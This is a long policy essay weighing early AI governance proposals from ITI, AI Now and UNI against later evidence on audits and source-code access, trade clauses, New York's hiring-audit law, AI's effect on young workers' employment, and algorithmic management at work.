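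Civil society is divided on federal pre-emption. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws while it works on a national framework. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety legislation, called in Fortune (2026) for a federal framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that another safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

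Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto a bill he considers too burdensome. For now, American companies must follow binding rules in some states, but elsewhere they are governed mostly by their own promises, including the safety frameworks several have written for their most advanced models.

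In late 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that agreeing international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. This approach fits ITI's long-standing wish for rules that work across borders. It would not satisfy the groups behind the Toronto Declaration, because a person can't sue a company for ignoring an international principle until a country makes it law.

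### What would settle the question

Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies, or the same product, under binding and voluntary rules. If a company sells one hiring program in both Germany and Texas, researchers could test it in both places with fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, before and after the EU's rules apply in December 2027. If unequal treatment fell in Germany but not in Texas, the law would be the most likely explanation. If it fell equally in both, researchers would need to find out whether the company had improved without the law or had used its European version everywhere because one product is cheaper to maintain than two.

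California's SB 53 allows another comparison because it applies to only some of the companies that made the White House commitments. Researchers could score all 16 companies again and see whether those under the law improved more than the others. They would have to measure conduct, such as how quickly a company fixes a flaw that an outsider has reported, rather than reuse the scoring method of Wang and colleagues. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety documents, so their scores under that method would rise even if the documents didn't change how they build their models.

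Evidence on costs should become easier to collect. From December 2027, economists can record what companies spend on high-risk systems and count the products that companies withdraw from Europe or never launch there. They should also check whether those products did much harm elsewhere, because a law that keeps a discriminatory hiring program off the market is working as intended. They would need to test the systems to find out, and companies still mostly decide who may do that.

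## Whether outsiders may inspect AI systems

In 2017 ITI asked governments not to require companies to hand over source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business, while Campolo and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to audit every system that a public agency uses in a high-stakes domain. These requests conflict only when an auditor needs the code. Many audits don't, because a company can disclose how its system performs without revealing the code, as Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute had argued.

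ITI also asked for less than the press suggested. It objected to governments demanding source code in exchange for market access. Flood wrote that ITI wanted governments to refrain from "wanting to examine source code", which would rule out even a court order. A welfare office that turns down a product it can't test is acting as a customer, and no company has a right to a sale. The harder disagreement is about regulators and how much anyone outside the company needs to see.

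### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, such as a limit on its error rates for different groups. The auditor may have access to some or all of the following:

- documentation, which describes the system's purpose, data and known limits, and can be anything from a one-page summary to full records of training and testing
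- test results, meaning the developer's own figures on how often the system is right or wrong
- queries, which let the auditor enter cases of their own choosing and read the outputs
- source code and training data, which show how the developer built the system and what it learned from

Suppose a welfare office uses a score to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. The score wrongly flags 400 of 8,000 honest claimants in one group (5 percent) and 300 of 2,000 in another (15 percent). The documentation might truthfully give a rate of 7 percent for all 10,000 honest claimants. Nobody could tell from that figure that honest claimants in the second group are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the first.

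An auditor can see the gap in test results if the vendor breaks them down by group, but has to trust the vendor's counts. With query access, the auditor can check those counts by running old claims through the scoring system and counting the wrong flags. To do this, the auditor must know which claimants were honest and which group each belonged to. The welfare office is more likely than the vendor to have that information, so the auditor may need the office's cooperation as much as the vendor's.

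Queries can also partly explain the gap. The auditor enters an invented claimant twice, changing one detail the second time, and sees whether the result changes. Suppose this shows that the score flags only people who have recently moved house. The auditor then looks at the honest claimants who had moved, 800 in the first group and 600 in the second, and finds that the score flagged half of them in each group. The score therefore treats movers in both groups alike, and the gap arises because 30 percent of the second group had moved, compared with 10 percent of the first.

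The auditor still doesn't know why the score counts moving against people. The source code would show the rule if a programmer had written it, but if a model learned the rule, the code would show only how the training worked, and the explanation would be in the training data. Perhaps the office had sent letters to old addresses, people who had moved missed their deadlines, and officials recorded the resulting overpayments as fraud. If the office knew this, it could correct its records and retrain the model.

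Even full access wouldn't settle whether the gap is unfair, because someone has to choose how to measure fairness, as in the dispute over COMPAS. But the example suggests that queries and the agency's records are enough to find most gaps of this kind, though tracing their cause often requires more access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to run queries, which protects trade secrets better than opening up the whole system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more access than that. "Black-box access" in its title means being able only to run queries, which is still more than the public could do with the systems AI Now called black boxes. The paper also describes a useful compromise in which auditors can run any test on a model's inner workings but can't copy its parameters.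 This would address much of the industry's fear of theft.

Outsiders often have less access than they need. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, and depends on the company for anything more. An organisation that licenses a system from a vendor usually has the system's logs and settings too, but not the model or the training data. The welfare office in the example could therefore find the gap but be unable to explain it.

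### What ITI accepted in 2022 and 2023

In its September 2022 principles on transparency, ITI accepted more disclosure than its 2017 text had suggested. It supported laws letting people get clear information about decisions that harmed their fundamental rights, and challenge those decisions. It also thought a regulator might benefit from seeing how a system performs on standard tests, how often it makes each kind of error, and how it compares with people doing the same task. These are close to the results Crawford wanted companies to disclose, but ITI didn't mention breaking them down by group, and without that breakdown the regulator in the welfare example would see only the 7 percent figure.

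ITI still opposed any duty to reveal source code. It argued that disclosure could expose trade secrets and help attackers manipulate a system, and that code wouldn't explain a decision. The last argument is mostly right about models that learn from data, but not about short formulas written by hand. ITI also said that requests for code should state who needs it and why, which implies that some requests could be granted.

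ITI and AI Now differ more on timing. ITI wanted transparency requirements to apply only after a system is in use, and thought earlier ones would be difficult or impossible to carry out efficiently. AI Now wanted companies to test their systems and publish the results before release. In the welfare example, waiting could put 700 honest people under suspicion before a regulator sees any figures. A vendor could have found this problem by testing the score on old claims, though some problems appear only in use.

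ITI also wanted the organisation that uses a system, rather than its developer, to be responsible for informing people about it. A developer can't foresee every use, as AI Now had also observed. But the organisation may not have the information it needs. ITI responded that a developer's terms of sale shouldn't prohibit disclosure, which helps only if the developer has given the organisation that information.

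A year later, Strayer (2023) repeated most of this to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of ITI in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*. He also recalled ITI's objection to a privacy bill that would have required companies to evaluate their algorithms and assess their impact. ITI considered these duties premature, and so broad that they might cover every algorithm. The complaint about breadth is reasonable, since a routine that sorts a list of names is an algorithm. The claim that the duties were premature is harder to defend, because Canada's federal government had required impact assessments of its own systems since 2020.

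As another reason to protect source code, Strayer told the senators that disclosing it would contravene "widely accepted best practices for digital trade". Six weeks later, the US government stopped promoting those practices at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A source-code clause is a promise between governments not to demand the code of each other's companies. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, contains a typical one. No member may require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using software (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023).

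The clause makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may order a company to provide its code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against leaks. The whole chapter also excludes government procurement, meaning what governments buy for themselves, so the welfare office could write a right to inspect the code into its contract without breaking the agreement. AI Now's first recommendation was about systems that governments buy.

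The clause mainly targets general rules that require every vendor to submit its code before selling a product. Under it, governments can still ask for error rates, and can probably require companies to let auditors run queries. It is unclear whether the clause also blocks routine inspections. The exceptions include "inspection" and "examination", but a company could argue that a check on every product isn't "specific", as the exceptions require. It is also unclear whether the clause covers AI models, because the agreement defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" and the weights of a neural network are numbers.

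The United States had long sought to protect source code from forced disclosure in trade talks, as CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* explains. Lawder's *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew 2019 proposals that would have barred countries in the WTO talks from requiring source code reviews. Her office wanted to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. In a statement that National Chengchi University (2023) quoted, it said that many countries were still examining their approach to source code and needed "enough policy space" for the debate. Some lawmakers and business groups objected that the withdrawal would put American companies at a disadvantage.

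The withdrawal changed what the United States asked for at the WTO, but it didn't amend the USMCA, and it didn't last. Under President Trump's second administration, the United States concluded ten trade agreements, with partners from Argentina to Taiwan. All ten contain a source-code clause, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) by CCIA, another technology trade association. The partners promise not to require American companies to provide source code "as a condition for doing business", which is almost exactly what ITI requested in 2017.

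All ten clauses keep the exception for specific investigations, but only five exclude government procurement. In the other countries, such as Guatemala and Jordan, an American vendor might argue that a ministry breaks the agreement if it demands to see the code of a system it is buying. The argument is weak, since one contract is hardly a condition for doing business in the whole country, but a small government that fears new tariffs may prefer to avoid the dispute.

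In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky asked the US Trade Representative to remove source-code secrecy from the USMCA, warning that lobbyists wanted to extend it to information about model weights (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They were right that the clause makes it harder to check code before anything has gone wrong. But they overstated the problem when they said such protections make it "virtually impossible" to hold companies to account, because regulators can still demand test results and, once they open an investigation, the code itself.

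The United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form that same month, which started a series of annual reviews. The digital trade chapter was still binding in October, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. ICPA had found no formal proposal on AI source code or weights.

### What happened when people tried to inspect public systems

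Courts have stopped governments from relying on secret systems but have not forced anyone to publish them. In the Houston teachers' case, the software company SAS treated its rating formula as a trade secret. The school district admitted that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without recalculating every score in the district, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores. The judge wrote that if a secret formula makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

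The Dutch court that ruled on SyRI, the welfare fraud system, took a similar approach. The law allowed the government to combine 17 categories of personal data. The state wouldn't reveal the risk model, even to the court, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court counted this refusal against the state. The risk of evasion would justify keeping some details from the public, but it doesn't explain why a judge or an independent expert couldn't see them in confidence.

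Both cases fit AI Now's first recommendation better than they fit a general right to see code. A vendor can keep its secret, but the government then can't use the product for decisions that people must be able to challenge. But establishing this through lawsuits is slow and depends on someone knowing that the system exists.

A 2017 New York City Council bill would have made agencies publish the source code of some decision systems and let people run their own data through them. The council passed a weaker version that created a task force. Some task force members complained that officials wouldn't even give them a list of the systems in use, and the group's final report of November 2019 didn't evaluate any particular system.

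The city still had no complete list nearly seven years later. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that it relied on agencies to report their own AI tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had made progress, such as a steering committee and a process for assessing risk. The law also required it to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate tools and handle complaints. As of August, the budget included six positions for the office, but the city had announced nothing more about its work.

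Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a new system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a long questionnaire, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by outside experts and a person making the final decision. Departments must publish the results.

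In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, but departments had published only about 20 assessments by then. Many of the tools were outside the rules, for example because they were older or didn't make decisions about people. The gap therefore shows how much depends on a rule's scope, but it doesn't show that departments ignored 280 assessments. Departments also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and may underestimate the risks of a project they want to go ahead.

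The Canadian rules on source code are a good model. A department that licenses a commercial system must keep the right to access and test it for a specific audit or investigation, with safeguards against leaks. It may authorise outsiders to do the work. The wording closely follows the exception in the USMCA, so Canada can keep its trade commitments and still let auditors see the code when they need it.

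A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine who receives a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. If an agency can't see the code, model or data, it must test the system another way, such as by running queries. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

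These rules adopt much of what AI Now proposed in 2017, including that an agency should stop using a system that hasn't passed a review. But the reviewer works for the agency, and outsiders get no right to run their own tests. The memorandum also dropped a separate Biden-era duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, although assessments still have to consider civil rights.

### New York's audit law for hiring software

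New York City went further with private employers than with its own agencies. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of certain hiring and promotion software. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require such audits of commercial systems.

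The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

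This ratio can miss a serious problem. In the welfare example, 95 percent of honest claimants in the first group avoid a flag, compared with 85 percent in the second. Dividing 85 by 95 gives 0.89, so the score satisfies the four-fifths rule even though it flags honest claimants in the second group three times as often. The New York audits also don't measure whether the software rejects qualified applicants, because they only count who advances.

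In the first months of the law, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion, relies on it alone or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same program and only one would need an audit. *Null Compliance* gets its title from this problem, since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

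Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing an audit with bad results could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer more.

The audits that did appear were often poor. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, and 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the missing applicants belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the true ratios could be below 0.8. On the more plausible assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

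Some auditors used artificial data, which the law permits when there are too few real cases. At least one generated applicants' scores at random, and random scores will usually show little bias even if the actual software is biased. Employers could also rely on data that the auditor had pooled from several companies, so readers often couldn't tell whether an audit's results applied to the employer that had posted it.

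Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller reviewed the responsible city agency in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarised the findings. The agency had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 percent never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

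The law failed mainly because it let employers decide whether it applied, accepted poor data and set no standard that a system had to meet. Secret source code explains very little of the failure. Access still mattered, because most employers lease the software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's system or training data. A better law would put duties on vendors too. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, a standard format and version numbers, which AI Now had asked for in 2017. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

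### What would show that audits reduce harm

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Better evidence comes from a voluntary test of face analysis programs. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for programs that classified people in photographs as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested new versions later that year, the error rate for these women had fallen from 35 to 17 percent at IBM, from 21 to 2 percent at Microsoft and from 35 to 4 percent at Megvii. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which weren't part of the first test, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group.

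The researchers could only query the programs, so an audit can evidently push companies to improve without anyone seeing their code. But nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos programs earlier, so they may have been improving too. Fewer errors also don't always mean less harm, since the police could use an accurate program to watch people who have done nothing wrong.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. If 40 cities each used their own welfare fraud score, a government could draw lots to choose 20 for an audit this year and audit the rest next year. Investigators who didn't know which cities had been chosen would then recheck a random sample of claims in all 40, including claims that the scores hadn't flagged. If honest claimants faced fewer wrongful investigations in the audited cities, the audits would be the likely reason. The investigators would also have to count the fraud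 that each score missed, because a score that flagged nobody would lead to no wrongful investigations but would also catch no fraud.

The trial should measure the total number of people harmed as well as the gap between groups. The welfare office in the example could close its gap by flagging 15 percent of honest claimants in both groups. It would then pass a test for equal error rates, but it would have 1,500 honest people under investigation instead of 700.

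## Whether the problem at work is skills or power

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) thought most AI would assist employees, so workers would mainly need new skills. AI Now and the union federation UNI expected employers to also use AI to control workers, which training does little to address. An audit can show whether an employer's software measures work accurately, but it can't determine who should set the pace of that work.

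### The two diagnoses

ITI believed that AI would take over part of a job and the worker would do the rest better, and that anyone whose job disappeared could train for another. It therefore asked the US government in 2018 for partnerships to prepare workers for "the jobs of the future".

Campolo and colleagues also took automation seriously. They reported a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that about a third of workplace tasks could be automated for most workers. McKinsey had written that 60 percent of occupations could have about a third of their activities automated. The two statements aren't equivalent, because some occupations employ far more people than others.

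Neither version shows how many jobs would disappear. If software takes over a third of the work of nine clerks, their employer could keep six and produce as much as before, or keep all nine and produce 50% more. The choice depends largely on whether customers want the extra output.

Campolo and colleagues thought researchers were neglecting a different change: the shift in the balance of power at work. Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a trip and couldn't see the destination, so they couldn't avoid short, unprofitable trips. When Uber wanted more cars on the road, it messaged drivers that they were close to an earnings target. More training would not have given drivers more time to decide or more information about the trip.

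Office and shop workers faced similar systems. Veriato's software recorded employees' browsing, emails and chats, took screenshots, and could warn people whose behaviour was unusual. Retailers used forecasts of customer numbers to replace fixed shifts with on-call work, which made it hard for staff to predict their income or arrange childcare.

AI Now formally recommended only more research and policymaking on such systems, but Campolo and colleagues thought unions and workers would probably need to help design them. They acknowledged that employers had closely controlled workers long before AI, and wanted researchers to find out what was new about these systems. UNI was already demanding consultation, explanations and appeals.

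### What retraining achieves

ITI's remedy depends on whether retraining works, and the evidence is mixed. In 2018 the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from around the world. The average effect was close to zero in the short run but became more positive after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills.

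A large American trial was less encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned people at job centres in 28 areas to different levels of help. Individual help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training produced no further gain within 30 months. Some participants were still studying for part of that time, so the trial may have missed later benefits.

The economist Benjamin Hyman followed workers for longer, studying about 300,000 Americans who had applied to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that offers retraining and income support to people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Some officials who decide on applications are stricter than others, so similar workers received different decisions partly by chance. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

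The best results come from programmes that train low-paid people for jobs in one industry. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that earnings rose by more than 10 percent in each, and by about a third or more in the most successful. But these programmes select applicants for basic skills and motivation, so they probably wouldn't work as well for everyone. Some of them also prepared people for entry-level jobs in IT support, and generative AI may now be able to do part of that work.

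Retraining can therefore raise earnings, but a government can't assume that a typical course will. These studies also began before generative AI, and a course helps only if employers are still hiring for the job it teaches.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hiring. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then compares employment by age.

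Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The study reports this difference as a 19 percent gap, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. The figure is easy to misread as a 19 percent loss of jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

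Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested ITI's claim that AI assists workers more than it replaces them. They used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, which separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed over tasks. Where people mostly used Claude for help, it did not fall similarly, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. ITI's description seems to fit experienced workers better than beginners, although the data covers only one company's models.

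One possible explanation is that AI more easily replaces knowledge people can write down and teach than knowledge they gain through practice. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but if true, it would be a problem for ITI's remedy, because courses mostly teach the knowledge that AI replaces more easily. A trainee bookkeeper who can't find a first job may never gain the experience that would make AI a useful assistant.

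The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, and they give good reasons for caution:

- Exposed jobs for young people had boomed during the pandemic. Compared with the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 percentage points and then lost about 30, so part of the fall was a return to normal.
- The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from about 18 points to 9 when the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have had other problems after the pandemic, but their education may also be exactly what AI replaces.
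- In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points and could have been chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

Higher interest rates and remote work explained little of the gap in the payroll data. Another team used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

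### France and Canada

French evidence is consistent with this. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) examined hires and departures and found that since late 2022 employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where generative AI can most easily perform or assist with tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

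Total employment did not differ significantly between employers that reported using AI intensively and other firms. Some employers may also have offered young people temporary contracts instead of permanent ones, which would make their work less secure without reducing the number of jobs. In June, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) had concluded that studies couldn't yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time had passed and few firms had adopted it.

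Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier study, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), listed other pressures on the labour market, including the pandemic, population growth from immigration and trade tensions with the United States.

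The studies disagree mainly about jobs less exposed to AI. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in these jobs grew, which makes AI a more plausible reason for the decline in more exposed jobs. In Canada, young people lost ground in both kinds of job, so a general slowdown is a better explanation. The American study also counts people in jobs, while the French one counts permanent hires, which can fall without reducing employment if fewer people leave their jobs.

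That is roughly what happened in France, where employers also ended fewer contracts. In the American data, employers were hiring fewer replacements for young workers in exposed jobs, who weren't leaving or losing those jobs more often than before.

This pattern fits neither diagnosis well. ITI wanted help for people whose jobs AI eliminates, but so far the people most affected may be those who were never hired. UNI wanted employers to negotiate with their current workers, who could easily agree to protect their own jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Neither remedy would help a 23-year-old applicant much unless it included paid entry-level places, such as apprenticeships.

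Retraining may still become more important for older workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes an estimate by Manning and Aguirre that about six million American workers are highly exposed to AI and would have a low capacity to adapt if they lost their jobs to it. Most of them are women in clerical and administrative jobs.

### How software manages people

Algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, direct, monitor, rate or dismiss workers, is already common. For a 2025 study, the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90 percent of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. These figures include fairly simple tools, such as software that records working time, so they don't show that most American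 firms let software dismiss workers.

Nearly two-thirds of managers also reported at least one concern about these tools, such as not knowing who was responsible for a wrong decision or being unable to follow the software's reasoning. An employee who asks such a manager for an explanation is unlikely to get a useful one.

The evidence on pay is strongest for drivers. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, the drivers' average earnings before costs fell from about £22 to £19 an hour, and Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. The drivers had volunteered, so they may not be typical, and more competition between drivers could also explain part of the fall. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures.

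The study was possible only because the drivers had used data protection law to obtain their records. This supports UNI's demand for access to workers' data, since each driver saw only their own fares and could hardly have discovered the overall change alone. The case also illustrates AI Now's concern, because Uber could change the terms of work through its software without negotiating.

Daniel Ravid and colleagues reviewed research on electronic monitoring at work, combining 94 samples that totaled more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and they found a small increase in stress. The average covers everything from call recording to keystroke counts, so some kinds may be much worse than others. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

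The pace of work can also cause physical injuries. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's internal studies had linked the speed of warehouse work to injuries, and that the company had rejected changes partly because of their effect on productivity. Amazon called the report misleading and disputed the internal findings. Heavy lifting and long shifts also cause injuries, so isolating the effect of speed requires comparing similar warehouses with different speed targets.

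An experiment at the clothing chain Gap gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan had some stores give staff more stable hours while others continued as before. Median sales rose by about 7 percent in the stores with more stable hours, partly because experienced employees worked more of the busy shifts. Managers had evidently been adjusting hours more often than was good for the business. An employer doesn't always lose money when workers get more control, although results from one retailer aren't enough to tell how often this is true.

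### The laws that followed

In 2017 Campolo and colleagues noted that Oregon was about to join New York, San Francisco and Seattle in requiring large employers to give notice of work schedules, and Oregon's governor signed the bill. Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin later compared workers in Seattle with similar workers in other cities. They found that Seattle's law made schedules more predictable, and that workers there slept better and had fewer financial difficulties. This is some of the best evidence that the problem is power, because a new right improved workers' lives without their having to learn new skills.

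Some state laws address the pace of warehouse work. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has prohibited quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Several other states have passed similar laws. In 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers proper notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fine. Workers who know their quotas can challenge them more easily, but the law doesn't give workers a say in setting them.

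The European Union's platform work directive goes much further for drivers, couriers and others who find work through an app. Member states must presume that these people are employees when the facts show that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have them reviewed. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or use data to predict whether they will join a union.

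Most of the rules on automated decisions also protect self-employed people. Platforms must consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems, which is close to what UNI asked for in 2017. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of its effects on pay or health.

The directive doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse or call centre, even if the employer uses much the same software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces.

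American states have been less consistent. A 2024 Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to even the most harmless tools.

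Newsom had a point that the bill was too broad, since a business shouldn't need to give legal notice for every program that sorts a list of shifts. But that justifies narrowing the notice requirements, not letting software dismiss people without a human decision. The veto also shows a weakness in ITI's general request for caution, because a training course wouldn't have given a wrongly dismissed worker a way to appeal.

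### Combining training and bargaining

The two remedies are mostly compatible, though they compete for money and attention. A government with a fixed budget may have to choose between training places and labour inspectors, and an employer may offer a course instead of discussing speed targets. But the same worker can need both. A call-centre agent whose company introduces a chatbot may need training to handle the harder calls that remain, and a lower hourly target because those calls take longer.

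Unions can make retraining part of a contract. In 2018 the union for hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology and free training for workers whose jobs it would affect. Its 2023 agreements added severance pay for people who lose their jobs to technology. Such contracts let workers enforce ITI's remedy, retraining. Severance pay also gives the employer a reason to choose useful courses, because a worker who can't be redeployed may cost more. Workers without a union would need similar rights in law.

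OECD surveys of workers and employers in manufacturing and finance also found that people reported better results from AI where their employer had trained or consulted them. That doesn't prove either measure caused the better results, since well-run companies may be more likely to do both.

A company with 80 call centres could separate the effects of training and negotiation when it introduces the same AI system everywhere. It could randomly assign 20 centres to offer training, 20 to negotiate targets and schedules with workers' representatives, 20 to do both and 20 to do neither. Researchers would compare hourly pay, sickness, departures and the number of beginners each centre hires. They would count beginners because a centre could improve conditions for its current staff by not hiring beginners. If training alone raised pay but sickness fell only where workers had negotiated their targets,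 training and negotiation would be solving different problems.

To study whole economies, statistical agencies would need to link payroll records to information about when each employer introduced AI and what it does there. Existing measures of exposure mostly estimate which tasks AI could perform, not whether a company uses it to draft letters, choose whom to hire or set the speed of a packing line. The payroll records would also have to include bonuses and variable pay, because the ADP study covered only base salaries and would have missed a change like the one the Uber drivers found.

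## Which risks the documents foresaw

By 2017, software scores were already affecting people's jobs, benefits and liberty. AI might also do much greater harm later, but the early recommendations differed on how much attention that possibility deserved, and most gave it very little.

### What each group worried about

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wrote mainly about safety, human control, bias and data security. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints ITI's commitments for industry, which include a responsibility to test for bias "before and throughout" the use of a system. Campolo and colleagues called for similar testing but also wanted companies to publish the results.

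Campolo and colleagues concentrated on near-term social harm, which they defined broadly. Writing in the first year of Donald Trump's presidency, they worried about what populist or authoritarian governments might do with AI. One of their examples was the Book of Life, a population register that apartheid South Africa ran with IBM's help from 1967 to 1983. The government used it to move people it classed as non-white into segregated neighbourhoods. The register had constant technical problems, but it still did great harm. Testing it for accuracy wouldn't have helped, since greater accuracy would have made segregation easier to carry out.

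They also drew on two researchers who wanted strict limits on autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro asked how an armed police robot would tell a threat from a gesture of cooperation. Heather Roff argued that the laws of war require human judgment about how much force is proportionate, and that commanders may not know how a weapon that learns will behave in battle. The union federation UNI included cyber warfare in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons.

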